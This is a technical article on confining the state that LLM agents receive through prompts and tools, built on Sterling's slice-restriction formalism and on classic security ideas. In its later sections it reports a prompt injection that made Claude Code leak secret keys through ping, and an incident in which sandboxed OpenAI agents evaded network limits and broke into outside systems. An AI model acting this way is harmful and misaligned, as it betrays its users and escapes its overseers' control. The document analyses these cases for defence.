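# Slice-restricted tool use for LLM agents: keeping tool calls and prompts within a declared state footprint

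## How agents receive state through prompts and tools

Slice restriction is a design rule for software systems in which large language models (LLMs) do some of the work. Such a system keeps data about its subject, such as a clinic's patients and their insurance claims. Under the rule, each model has a fixed part of that data, called its slice, and everything that reaches the model must come from that slice. Sterling (2026) formalised the rule in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* for Agentic Redux, an architecture in which several LLMs work on one shared body of data. Computer scientists had the same aim in the 1970s and 1980s, when they wanted to limit what an untrusted program could read, change or pass on, and much of the vocabulary still comes from them.

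### One turn of the agent loop

An LLM takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or query a database. The software around it makes it an agent by sending it a prompt, reading the output, carrying out any action the output requests and then sending a longer prompt. Developers often call this software a harness. *SkVM* (2026) lists its jobs, which include registering the tools, dispatching the calls and controlling how much of the conversation history goes into the model's input. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, uses "agent" more loosely, for any component that answers a prompt, with or without tools.

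Suppose a clinic runs a billing agent, and an employee wants to know whether the insurer will pay for a patient's lab test. One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The software assembles a prompt. Weber divides a prompt into an instruction, which sets the model's general behaviour, a context part about the present circumstances, and the task. Here the instruction might be to check claims against the insurer's rules, the context might hold the patient's recent claims, and the task is the employee's question. The prompt also describes the available tools. A tool is a function that the software will run at the model's request, for example one that looks up claims by patient number and date.
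2. The model outputs either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In the small example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the request consists of the tool name "get_weather" and the location San Francisco. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is explicit that the model never runs anything on its own.
3. The software runs the tool. It holds the function's code, the address of the service and the credentials. The claims tool therefore logs in to the database with an account that belongs to the clinic's software, and the database checks the permissions of that account. The model has no account.
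4. The software adds the result to the context, meaning all the text that the model receives, and calls the model again. In the weather example the result is 15 degrees and partly cloudy, and the model turns it into a sentence for the user.

The loop repeats until the model outputs an answer without making another request. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes a way to authorise tool calls, describes this loop in symbols. At step $t$, the model receives a context $h_t$ and proposes a set of calls $C_t$. A controller outside the model lets a subset $E_t$ of them run. Appending their results $O_t$ to $h_t$ gives the next context, $h_{t+1}$.

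As the symbols show, tool results accumulate in the prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that the prompt grows with the conversation and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls while answering one message, enough to fill the model's context window (the most text it can handle in one call). Data that enters the context at the third call is normally still there at the three-hundredth unless the software has trimmed it, so one bad tool result can affect every later step.

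### Two routes for data, and who controls them

Software can write data about the clinic into the billing agent's prompt, or a tool can return it. Retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique for answering questions from a collection of documents, can use either route, and Weber compares the two versions. In the older version, software cuts the documents into chunks, converts each chunk into a vector, finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to that of the user's question and inserts them into the prompt. The model plays no part in the search. In the newer "agentic" version, the model requests a search through a tool call and receives the passages as the result. Because the same passage can arrive either way, restricting only the prompt or only the tools leaves the other route open.

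*ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against hostile text, lists other kinds of input: tool descriptions, tool returns, retrieved documents, stored memories, installed skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) and messages from other agents. Either the software places each of these in the prompt or a tool returns it.

The model controls neither route; what an agent sees ultimately depends on the people who write the prompt builder and the tools. The software writes the prompt before the model runs. The model does choose the tool and its arguments, which affect what comes back, but it does not write the tool's code. If a programmer found it convenient to have the claims tool return the whole patient record, a model that requests only two claims still receives the clinical notes.

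This may not matter much when one agent works on one person's files, but it matters a good deal when several agents share a data store. Sterling gives an example with a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing, and each sees only its own local data. If both spend, each has followed its own rules, but the system is $5,000 over budget. Database researchers call this kind of failure write skew.

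Showing every agent everything does not solve the problem, since both agents could read the full budget at the same moment and then both spend. Giving all the work to a single agent would solve it, as Sterling grants, but a faulty step by that agent could then do damage anywhere in the system. Agentic Redux keeps the agents separate and has them submit proposed changes to a meta-agent, a separate component that sees all the data. The meta-agent checks each proposal against rules such as the spending cap, and it alone makes the change. Because the meta-agent does the checking, the other agents no longer need to see all the data, but someone still has to decide how much each one sees.

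Confidentiality is another reason to check what state an agent receives. One of Sterling's test cases is an organisation that finds security flaws in other people's software and reports them privately. It may be discussing flaw A with one company and flaw B with another. The agent tracking the first company's repair work should receive no information about flaw B, because anything in its context could end up in a message to the wrong company.

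An outsider may also steer an agent into passing on what it knows. In a prompt injection, text that arrived as data, such as a web page or an e-mail, leads the model to change its tool calls. This can happen because instructions, user requests and tool results all go into one continuous sequence, with only special markers to tell them apart (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result because, as *RAISED* (2026) points out, some are legitimate, such as a web form that tells the user to enter a code from their inbox.

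### Four older ideas

*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and compared it to the military "need-to-know" rule. For the clinic, it means giving the billing agent's tools a database account that can read claims but not clinical notes. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. It also helps with auditing, because investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

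The principle is harder to apply to agents than it looks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, contrasts agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can change halfway through, so nobody can list the necessary privileges in advance. Sterling's architecture avoids much of this difficulty by fixing beforehand each agent's job and the data fields that job may use, but this limits the architecture to work that people can divide up in this way.

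A *confused deputy* is a program that holds authority from two sources and uses the wrong one when carrying out a request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) took the term from an incident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the company's billing records.

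The compiler combined the user's choice of file with its own permission to write, so no single line of code was at fault. Hardy stresses that the compiler had no way to indicate which authority it meant to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. The clinic's claims tool is in much the same position. It gets the patient number from the model and its authority from the clinic's database account, and checking that account alone cannot establish whether this agent should see this patient's data.

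The *confinement problem* is how to prevent a program from passing on data it has permission to use. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can access only what the customer gives it, it may leak that data to the program's owner, usually without the customer noticing. In Lampson's best-known example, the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the program can encode private data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills limits the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures.

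Lampson sorted the escape paths into three categories: storage that others can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. A program can use a covert channel by signaling through its effect on the computer's speed, for instance. A program is confined if it cannot call any other program and keeps no memory between runs, but Lampson thought total isolation impractical. It is even less practical for an agent, which is useful largely because it can call tools.

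A recent attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked much as the bill does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden prompt in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run "ping", a command that tests network connections, with the stolen data inside the address. Looking up the address sent the data to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had allowed ping without it.

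*Noninterference* is the requirement that what one party does must have no effect on what another party sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for any system that takes commands from users and shows them outputs. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from all users, let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from group $G$ struck out, and let $\text{out}(w,u)$ be what user $u$ sees afterwards. Group $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every possible $w$,

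$$\text{out}(w,u) = \text{out}(P_G(w),u).$$

Their example is a file that does not exist at the start. If other users' power to create, write, change or delete the file must not interfere with $u$, then $u$ will always get the reply that the file does not exist, whatever the others have done to it. An "access denied" message that appeared only once the file existed would also break the rule.

The definition contains nothing about permissions, passwords or any other mechanism. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, saw this as its chief advantage over definitions based on access control, since people can easily build systems that follow an access policy exactly and are still plainly insecure. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that they did not try to cover what a user can infer, by logic or statistics, from information the user is allowed to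 have.

An agent can pass an audit of its own permissions under least privilege and satisfy confinement, yet still violate noninterference. Suppose the clinic's claims tool is changed so that it runs under its own account and returns only claims, sorted by a severity score from the clinical notes. The billing agent has no access to the notes, so the audit would find nothing wrong. If the agent also can't send data out of the clinic, confinement holds. Noninterference fails because a change in the notes can change the order of the list. Confinement can also fail when the agent's inputs don't depend on the notes. For example, the agent might post a patient's claims on a public website, which no test of its inputs would detect.

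Sterling presents the confinement of agents as a generalisation of Lampson's problem and an analogue of least privilege, but Lampson was concerned with what leaves a program, whereas Sterling's rule restricts what an agent can observe and what it can directly change. The restriction on observation is closer in form to noninterference, with data outside the slice taking the place of other users' commands. If that data changes and the slice does not, the agent should receive exactly what it would have received before.

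## What a footprint and a slice are, and the rule built on them

To test that requirement, we need to know exactly which data is inside the slice. Sterling defines this with a list of field names for each role. The definitions fill only a page or two, but choosing the list and writing software that keeps to it are harder.

The worked example is a clinic that orders urine drug tests. Arizona's Medicaid program, AHCCCS, pays for a limited number of them. A presumptive test gives a general result, such as "opioids detected", while a definitive test costs more and identifies the particular drug and its concentration. The number of definitive tests that AHCCCS covers depends on the patient's abstinence tier, which is based on the number of days since the patient last tested positive. AHCCCS covers three definitive tests in 90 days for a patient in the tier for 90 days or more, and one every seven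 days for a patient in the tier for 0 to 30 days. Sterling built Agentic Redux to tell people reliably whether AHCCCS would pay.

### Fields, footprints and slices

Let $D$ be the domain, meaning the subject that the system deals with. Sterling describes its data with a finite set of field names, $\text{Fields}_D$, and a function $\tau_D$ that gives each field a type, such as a number or a list of claims. A state assigns one value of the right type to every field:

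$$\text{State}_D = \prod_{f \in \text{Fields}_D} \tau_D(f).$$

The product sign means "one value for each field", and $s.f$ is the value of field $f$ in state $s$.

A *footprint* is any subset $F$ of $\text{Fields}_D$. Restricting a state to $F$, written $s \upharpoonright F$, keeps the values of the fields in $F$ and discards the rest. Suppose the clinic's state has four fields: consecutiveDays, tier, claimHistory and rationale, which holds the reason for the latest test order. The first two names are Sterling's, and the other two are simplified stand-ins. If $F$ contains only claimHistory, the restriction leaves only the claims.

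Roles get their footprints from the work they do. A process $p$ is a piece of that work, such as checking a claim, and $\text{footprint}(p)$ contains every field that the process reads or writes. A role $r$ is a job with a set of processes, $\text{procs}(r)$, and its footprint is the union of theirs:

$$\text{footprint}(r) = \bigcup_{p \in \text{procs}(r)} \text{footprint}(p).$$

The *slice* for role $r$ in state $s$ is then the state restricted to that footprint:

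$$\text{project}_D(s,r) = s \upharpoonright \text{footprint}(r).$$

$\text{Slice}_D(r)$ is the type of all such slices. The footprint is a list of field names that stays the same while the system runs. The slice holds the values of those fields, so it changes whenever one of them changes.

A footprint includes even the fields that a process writes but never reads. If the lab-order role has to add an entry to the claim history, its footprint includes claimHistory and the agent receives the whole history. Agents in Agentic Redux propose changes to the meta-agent and never write to the state themselves, so showing them these fields is optional. A stricter version could build the slice from only the fields that a role reads.

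The other is that a footprint selects fields, not records. A footprint that includes claimHistory cannot be limited to one patient's claims. To confine an agent to one patient, a builder has to give each patient a separate state or separately named fields. Sterling's formal model attaches a single entity's identifier to each state, which suggests separate states. But the security-disclosure example, where one agent's slice must cover a single vulnerability, also has rules that count reports across all vulnerabilities. Anyone who applies the definitions to a real database will have to decide which approach to use.

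### Deriving the clinic's roles

The fields and processes come from an ontology, a structured description of the things in a subject area and the relations between them. In Sterling's method, a human expert writes the ontology and an LLM then derives the roles. The procedure, called Role Derivation, has five steps.

1. List every process in the ontology.
2. For each process, list everything it needs to read or write. This is its footprint.
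3. Group the processes whose footprints substantially overlap.
4. Define one role for each group, with the union of the group's footprints.
5. Verify that no role touches state that its processes do not need. If one does, go back and define finer-grained roles.

For the clinic, the result is three roles.

| Role | What its agent receives |
|---|---|
| LabOrder | The clinical reasons for ordering a test |
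| Billing | The patient's past claims |
| Clinical | The data used to track the patient's abstinence tier |

None of the three agents has enough data to decide whether AHCCCS will pay. Sterling gives the example of David, a patient in the tier for 90 days or more. David has a negative definitive test on March 23. On March 26 a presumptive test detects opioids, and the provider orders another definitive test the same day to confirm it. A biller who still has the old tier on file would count two definitive tests in 90 days and expect payment. But the positive result has moved David to the tier for 0 to 30 days, and this is his second definitive test within a week, so AHCCCS won't cover it. The meta-agent makes the decision because only it has the claim history, the new tier and the information from lab ordering, all of which are needed for a correct answer.

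The verification in step 5 is weaker than it appears, because every role that follows the definition of a role's footprint passes it. Formally, a role assignment is well-formed if every field $f$ in $\text{footprint}(r)$ is also in the footprint of some process in $\text{procs}(r)$. But the role's footprint is defined as the union of those process footprints, so the condition always holds. The check could catch an extra field that a programmer added while typing out a role's footprint by hand, but not a process footprint that was too wide from the start. If the LLM wrongly lists clinical notes among the things that claim checking needs, the notes go into the union and the role still passes.

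Someone who knows the work has to judge whether a process needs a field. The definitions make this easier because, as Sterling points out, a reviewer can audit a role by comparing its list of processes with the footprint.

The grouping step is also loosely specified. The definitions set no threshold for "substantially overlap", and a single role that performed every process would satisfy them too. Sterling calls fine-grained roles a best practice, not a logical requirement. A broad role can expose unneeded state even when all of its processes are legitimate, because the agent receives the entire slice whichever process it is carrying out. Suppose the billing role also files appeals, which require the clinical rationale. The billing agent would then receive the rationale during every routine claim check. A separate appeals role would prevent this but add another agent to run.

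### Derived fields and shared invariants

The clinic's code stores tier and consecutiveDays in one "abstinence" record. Sterling still counts them as two fields because they are distinct in the ontology, so a footprint can contain one without the other.

This separates them less than one might hope. An agent that receives consecutiveDays can work out the tier from the AHCCCS regulations, so leaving tier out of its footprint withholds nothing. An agent that receives only the tier still learns a range, and if that range is 0 to 30 days, the agent can infer that the patient tested positive within the last month, which is probably the most sensitive fact in the record.

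Neither agent breaks the rule. Two states can both have the tier "90 or more" even though the patient has gone 95 days in one and 200 in the other. An agent with tier alone correctly receives the same slice in both. It learns about the days only through a field that someone decided to show it. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which applies information-flow theory to LLM agents, writes that a declassification policy "specifies what high information may be released". A footprint doesn't include this information. It lists the name "tier", and a reader has to know from elsewhere that the tier is calculated from the days. The ontology marks tier as derived, but the flat list of fields omits that fact. A builder could keep it by noting each derived field's source fields beside it.

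An invariant is a statement about the state that must always be true, and its footprint is the set of fields it refers to. In the main text, Sterling classifies an invariant as *local* if its footprint lies entirely within one worker's footprint, and as *cross-cutting* if its footprint overlaps those of at least two workers. Under Definition A.10 in the appendix, an invariant is cross-cutting only if its footprint does not fit inside any role's footprint. The two versions differ, although Sterling describes them as matching.

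Suppose the billing role has the fields claimHistory and weeklyLimit, and the lab-order role also has claimHistory so that it can avoid ordering a test the patient has just had. An invariant requires the number of claims in a week to stay within the limit. Both of its fields are in the billing footprint, and claimHistory is also in the lab-order footprint. Under Definition A.10, this invariant is local. Under the main text's definitions, which can overlap, it is both local and cross-cutting. An invariant that combined claimHistory with a fraud flag that no agent receives would be cross-cutting under Definition A.10, but if only one role had claimHistory, it would fit neither of the main text's categories.

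The difference matters because the main text allows a worker to enforce local invariants and assigns cross-cutting ones to the meta-agent. A builder who combined that rule with the appendix's definition could leave the weekly limit to the billing agent, even though the lab-order agent also proposes changes to the same claim history. The formal model prevents this because the meta-agent tests every invariant, local or cross-cutting, against every proposed state. Builders would be better off doing the same and using the classification only as a description.

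### The agent as a function

With slices in place, Sterling can define an agent. An agent for role $r$ is a function

$$\alpha_r : \text{Slice}_D(r) \times \Omega \rightharpoonup \text{Action}_D(r).$$

It takes a slice and an oracle trace and returns an action, which is a proposed change such as marking a claim as covered. $\Omega$ is the set of all oracle traces, and $\omega$ is one of them. The half arrow means the function is partial, so for some inputs it may never return anything, for example because it runs forever.

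The *oracle trace* $\omega$ is the recorded sequence of outside inputs to a run. It includes the model's replies, the results of tool calls, random numbers, timestamps and the order in which the agents take their turns. The trace is useful because an LLM can answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes it hard to prove anything about a run. If the replies are an input, the rest of the system is deterministic. A theorem that holds for every possible $\omega$ then holds for every reply the model could give and every order in which the agents could act.

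In each turn, the software takes an item from $\omega$ to choose a role, computes that role's slice from the current state, and calls the agent with the slice and the trace. The agent returns an action, and the meta-agent computes the state that the action would produce and tests that state against the invariants. The formal language has no way to store a slice, so each call starts from current data.

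An agent has to satisfy three conditions.

1. *Typed output.* Any action it returns belongs to its own role.
2. *Slice-only state dependence.* Apart from the slice, it receives nothing that depends on the domain state. It gets no fields from outside the footprint and no other agent's slice.
3. *Oracle determinism.* The same slice and the same trace always give the same action.

These conditions constrain only the agent's interface. Sterling allows the agent to be an ordinary algorithm, an LLM with prompts built from the slice, or a person typing decisions at a terminal.

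Slice restriction takes its name from the rule of slice-only state dependence, which applies to tools as well as prompts. Sterling explains in Remark A.24 that a tool that read a field outside $\text{footprint}(r)$ would break this rule by bringing outside state into the agent's output. Both faulty versions of the claims tool described earlier break it, because one returns the whole patient record and the other sorts claims by a severity score from the clinical notes.

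Sterling argues that the type excludes such tools, because an agent of this type can build its queries only from the slice and take its answers only from $\omega$. This assumes that nothing in $\omega$ depends on the domain state, which is doubtful for a tool that queries the clinic's live database. For software outside the formal language, Sterling points to a governance layer, such as the one in Microsoft's Agent Framework, to enforce the same restriction at run time.

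*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) uses a similar condition under another name. An update to shared work is legal only if it reads and writes through its declared interfaces and depends only on its "local view" and on declarations fixed in advance. This condition applies to the update, whereas Sterling restricts everything the agent receives.

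### Proposition 1 and noninterference

Sterling's Proposition 1 has two parts. The first, *observation confinement*, covers any role $r$, any agent $\alpha_r$ for it, any trace $\omega$ and any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$. If

$$\text{project}_D(s_1,r) = \text{project}_D(s_2,r),$$

then

$$\alpha_r(\text{project}_D(s_1,r),\omega) = \alpha_r(\text{project}_D(s_2,r),\omega),$$

and if the agent returns an action in one case, it returns one in the other. In other words, an agent acts identically in any two states that give it the same slice, provided the outside inputs are also the same.

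The proof is that the agent is a function of a slice and a trace. Both are the same in both cases by assumption, so the agent returns the same result.

The second part, *write-authority confinement*, is that calling an agent changes nothing in the system's state, including the audit log and the queue of proposals awaiting human review. Sterling proves this from the formal rule for calling an agent, which has the same state $s$ before and after the call. The proposition covers only the system's own records. If the billing agent used a tool that e-mailed the insurer, $s$ would be unchanged and the proposition would still hold.

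The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definition of an agent. No function of the right type could violate observation confinement. Someone running a clinic would have to examine the code that builds the prompt and the code of every tool to find out whether their billing agent has that type, because the proposition doesn't establish this.

Noninterference usually requires more effort to prove. Chong, in *Language-Based Security*, a set of lecture notes, gives a compact version for programs whose variables are either low (public) or high (secret). Write $m_1 =_L m_2$ when two memories agree on all the low variables, and $\langle c, m\rangle \Downarrow m'$ when running program $c$ from memory $m$ ends in memory $m'$. Then $c$ is noninterfering if, for all memories,

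$$m_1 =_L m_2 \;\wedge\; \langle c,m_1\rangle \Downarrow m_1' \;\wedge\; \langle c,m_2\rangle \Downarrow m_2' \;\Rightarrow\; m_1' =_L m_2'.$$

Observation confinement has the same structure as noninterference, with the slice in place of the low variables and the rest of the domain state in place of the high ones. Both compare two situations that differ only in hidden data and require the visible result to be the same. According to Sabelfeld and Myers's survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), comparing two executions this way is the usual method of showing that noninterference holds.

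However, the program $c$ runs on the whole memory and could read the secrets, so a proof has to show that they never influence the public output. Sterling's agent never receives the hidden fields. In a real system, the components that resemble $c$ are the prompt builder and the tools, which have access to everything but are supposed to pass on only part of it. Someone would need to prove noninterference for them.

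Another difference is that Chong's formula covers a program's whole run, while observation confinement covers a single call to an agent. Between calls, the meta-agent accepts or rejects proposals based on the whole state, so over a series of proposals an agent may be able to infer something about fields it never receives.

Another weakness is that Proposition 1, though true, gives no protection when a withheld field is derived from one the agent receives. Suppose an agent receives consecutiveDays but not tier. Proposition 1 guarantees that it acts identically in two states with the same number of days and different tiers. But the number of days determines the tier. A patient with 95 days, for example, can only be in one tier, so at least one of those two states could never occur.

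Because these properties compare two runs, a record of one run can't establish them. *Local Allow, Global Deny* explains that software monitoring an agent observes a single run and may halt it, so it can enforce only properties that a single run can violate. A monitor could block a prompt that contained clinical notes, but it couldn't be used to determine, from one list of claims, whether the notes had determined the order. A tester could find out by changing the notes, keeping the claims the same, and comparing the two lists. Sabelfeld and Myers describe another option, analyzing a program's code before it runs, which can account for every path the program might follow.

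### What the agent type leaves out

The function $\alpha_r$ takes only the slice and the trace as inputs, not messages from other agents or memory of earlier calls.

Sterling deliberately leaves out messages, so the billing agent can learn about the clinical agent's work only if the meta-agent accepts a change to a field in both their footprints. Other designs are more permissive. In the formal model of *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), each agent has a memory module and a set of tools, and agents can message one another directly. Such a system fits Sterling's type only if its builders turn the messages into fields.

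An agent lacks memory only between calls. Within a single call, it can take many items from the trace, so the whole loop of model replies and tool results can run there, with the context growing as usual. The next call starts again from the current slice. Many agents in use don't work this way. *CoAgent* (2026), which covers agents that share files and databases, describes an agent's context as append-only throughout a session. The production agent configuration that Liu (2026) reproduces in *$\lambda_A$* includes a stored memory of 20 entries.

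Carrying a conversation over from one call to the next can break observation confinement even if all the data in it was permitted. Suppose a claim is pending on Monday and denied on Tuesday, and the billing agent's conversation contains both facts. If the claim had been approved on Monday instead, Tuesday's slice could be the same, yet the agent might act differently because its conversation would be different. The problem is worse if the agent's role changes between calls, since an agent that moved from the clinical role to the billing role with its conversation intact would still have the patient's abstinence tier.

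The simplest fix is to empty the conversation before each call, which fits the definition exactly. Builders who need memory could instead make it a field of the domain state and include it in the footprint. The memory would then be part of the slice, but the meta-agent would have to approve every addition to it. Builders could not put the memory in the oracle trace, because an old conversation contains values from old slices and so depends on the domain state.

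A third possibility is to change the type. With $M$ as the set of possible memories, an agent could be a function

$$\alpha_r : \text{Slice}_D(r) \times M \times \Omega \rightharpoonup \text{Action}_D(r) \times M,$$

which takes in a memory and returns an updated one. Observation confinement would then have to assume equal memories as well as equal slices, and somebody would have to show that the memory itself came only from slices that the role was allowed to receive.

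*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents with memory built in. The language treats the conversation with the model as the program's state, and the conversation carries a label that rises to cover whatever the program adds. In the paper's noninterference theorem, the two runs must start from conversations that an observer cannot tell apart, either because the conversations are identical or because the observer may read neither. The language also has a command that clears the conversation and another that works on a temporary copy, then restores the original. A program that cleared the conversation before each call would behave like Sterling's memoryless agent, though by the programmer's choice rather than because of the architecture.

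Liu's language, $\lambda_A$, also has memory, and every pass through the agent's loop writes a summary to it. The language wouldn't help with slice restriction as it stands, because everything that enters or leaves the model is typed as plain text, so nothing separates permitted fields from the rest.

### Allowlists, permissions and context windows

Developers already limit agents with *tool allowlists*, which name the tools an agent may call and are easy to confuse with footprints. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, for example, each agent has a subset of the system's tools. An allowlist doesn't determine what data those tools return. If the clinic limited its billing agent to one tool, but that tool returned the whole patient record, the agent would still receive far more than its slice. The billing and clinical agents could also share one search tool and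 have different footprints, as long as the tool searched only the fields of the role that called it.

An *access permission* determines who may open a file or query a table. Sabelfeld and Myers note that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. Once a program has legitimately read something, the permission has no effect on where the information goes next. Permissions therefore allow the severity-sorted list of claims, which a footprint is meant to exclude. One practical advantage of permissions is that databases and operating systems already enforce them, while a footprint is only a declaration until somebody writes code to enforce it.

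Much of the text in a *context window*, such as instructions and tool descriptions, is unrelated to the domain state. The rest may be out of date, whereas a slice always has the current value. *CoAgent* describes the result of a read as an immutable perception, because the value stays in the context as a fixed premise even if the original changes. If an agent had read David's tier before March 26, its context could still contain "90 or more" after the tier had dropped. The software has to trigger a new read or notify the agent of the change. A context may also contain less than the slice, if the prompt builder leaves out fields that the task doesn't require.

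### Where the word "footprint" comes from

The term "footprint" comes from separation logic, a method of proving that programs handle memory correctly. O'Hearn (2019), in *Separation Logic*, explains that the method's "frame rule" lets a proof focus on the resources that a component accesses, which are its footprint. If a program is proved to work on two memory cells, the rule extends the result to a memory with millions of cells and guarantees that the program leaves the others unchanged.

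The idea turned out to be hard to define. Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, recount that O'Hearn first took the footprint to be the smallest memory on which a program can run without a fault. Hongseok Yang found that this did not work. Suppose a program requests a new memory cell, stores its address in a variable $x$ and then gives the cell back. The program runs safely on an empty memory, so O'Hearn's definition would give it an empty footprint. But if some cell $l$ is already in use, the new cell can't be $l$, and the program must end with $x \neq l$. A cell that the program never accessed has affected its result. Raza and Gardner's own definition therefore counts memories with one occupied cell among this program's footprints. The severity-sorted list of claims involves the same gap between the data a component handles directly and the data that can influence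 what it gets.

Sterling uses the word "footprint" without citing separation logic. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, credit separation logic but apply the term to agents differently. They define a footprint as everything a task reads and writes, including the agent's own context, the plan kept by the software that coordinates the agents, and outside systems such as databases. They use it to detect conflicts between agents working in parallel, and they record it as the work proceeds because they think nobody can fix it in advance.

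One of their examples supports that view. Several agents had to remove an outdated argument from Django, a widely used web framework. The plan gave each agent its own part of the code, and no two were expected to write to the same place. But two agents wrote to the same test file, and one of them also used debugging code that relied on an attribute an earlier step had deleted. Every agent completed its task, and the dependence on the deleted attribute became apparent only when the final tests failed.

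A declared footprint is probably more realistic for the clinic, where regulations determine most of what each process has to look up, than for open-ended programming. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything an agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs. A clinic could do both, and compare that record with the declared footprint to find reads that its designers had missed.

### The state of the proofs

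Sterling's paper provides proofs and working code for the clinic and for security disclosure, but no measured comparison with other architectures. It includes no experiment on whether agents restricted to slices leak less or make fewer mistakes than agents that receive everything, or on how much useful work they lose.

The formal definitions and proofs are in an appendix, which Sterling describes as about 10% the author's own text and 90% LLM-generated, produced through extensive prompting and repeated revision. Sterling found errors in earlier versions of some proofs and considers the published ones sound. The proof of Proposition 1 is correct and takes about a minute to check. The surrounding text has mistakes. Besides the mismatch over cross-cutting invariants, it cites a "Theorem 5", which the paper doesn't contain, for the claim that a well-typed system can never get stuck. The actual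 type-safety theorem, Theorem 3, explicitly allows a system to get stuck when an agent fails to return an action. Neither mistake affects Proposition 1.

Other work on formal languages for agents has used proofs that a computer checks step by step. Garby and colleagues wrote all of theirs in the language Lean, and Liu proved 42 theorems in Coq, a similar system. Garby and colleagues also tested an agent on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Sterling's definitions are simple enough to translate into Lean too. This would expose inconsistencies like the one over type safety, but it would not show that a particular clinic's prompts and tools fit the agent type.

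## Reasons for the rule and the case against it

A builder could accept these definitions and still decide that the rule isn't worth the trouble, because it requires writing an ontology, keeping the footprints up to date and accepting that agents will lack information. The rule is supposed to limit the damage from a bad step, make decisions easier to review, give agents consistent data and keep distractions out of their context. Limiting damage is by far the strongest reason for it.

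### Limited damage

The argument has three premises.

1. Any step an agent takes may go wrong, whether through the model's own error or through text that an attacker planted.
2. When a step goes wrong, anything in the agent's context may end up in its output.
3. An agent cannot disclose a record it never received, except by guessing.

If all three premises are true, withholding a field limits the damage however badly the model behaves. Sterling's threat model assumes an extreme form of the first premise, in which agents can make any proposal, including deliberately harmful ones.

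The second premise holds even without an attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a test of three models on 20 everyday requests that contained personal information. When the user wanted to e-mail a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". One model sent a user's Social Security number and income to an accountant. Slice restriction wouldn't have prevented this, because the details were in the requests themselves. It limits how much an agent can leak, but it doesn't protect the data inside the slice. A billing agent, for example, could still send a patient's claims to the wrong insurer.

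The third premise depends on the software withholding the data, and some critics doubt that any software can contain a sufficiently capable agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident that supports their view. It happened during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards turned off and no outside attacker directing the agents. Agents in separate sandboxes found that they shared a package registry, a service for downloading software, and used it to communicate with one another and get around network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

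The paper responds that the containment was incomplete because its designers had restricted direct connections but left the registry able to make requests on the agents' behalf. That seems right, but it means the third premise takes a lot of work to establish. In the clinic, any cache or scratch folder that two roles share could carry a field from one slice into another, so someone has to check them all.

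Another objection is that developers could train models to leave unneeded data alone. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalised it for using more authority than each task required. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%. On a benchmark from another research group, however, the model chose needlessly powerful tools 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. Training on a further 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the figure to 38%. Tu and Tu conclude that such training should supplement permission checks and sandboxes. Withholding a field works whether or not the effects of training carry over to a new setting.

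### Review and replay

In Sterling's model, the same slice and oracle trace always give the same action, so anyone with a record of both can reproduce a decision. A reviewer can also read the role's declaration to see which fields the agent received.

The formal audit log doesn't contain enough for replay because it omits the slice and the trace. Each entry in the basic version has an identifier, a time, an outcome and the proposed action, plus the failed invariant and a message if the meta-agent did not approve the proposal. A reviewer can rebuild the slice by starting from the initial state, applying the approved actions in order and restricting the result to the role's footprint. This works because the function that applies actions is deterministic and the meta-agent handles one proposal at a time. A reviewer can't rebuild the trace this way, so a builder who wants replay has to store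 the model's replies and the tool results separately.

Replay also confirms only that the surrounding software turned the model's recorded replies into that action, because it reuses those replies instead of calling the model. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model would answer the same way later, or with a different slice, has to call the model again.

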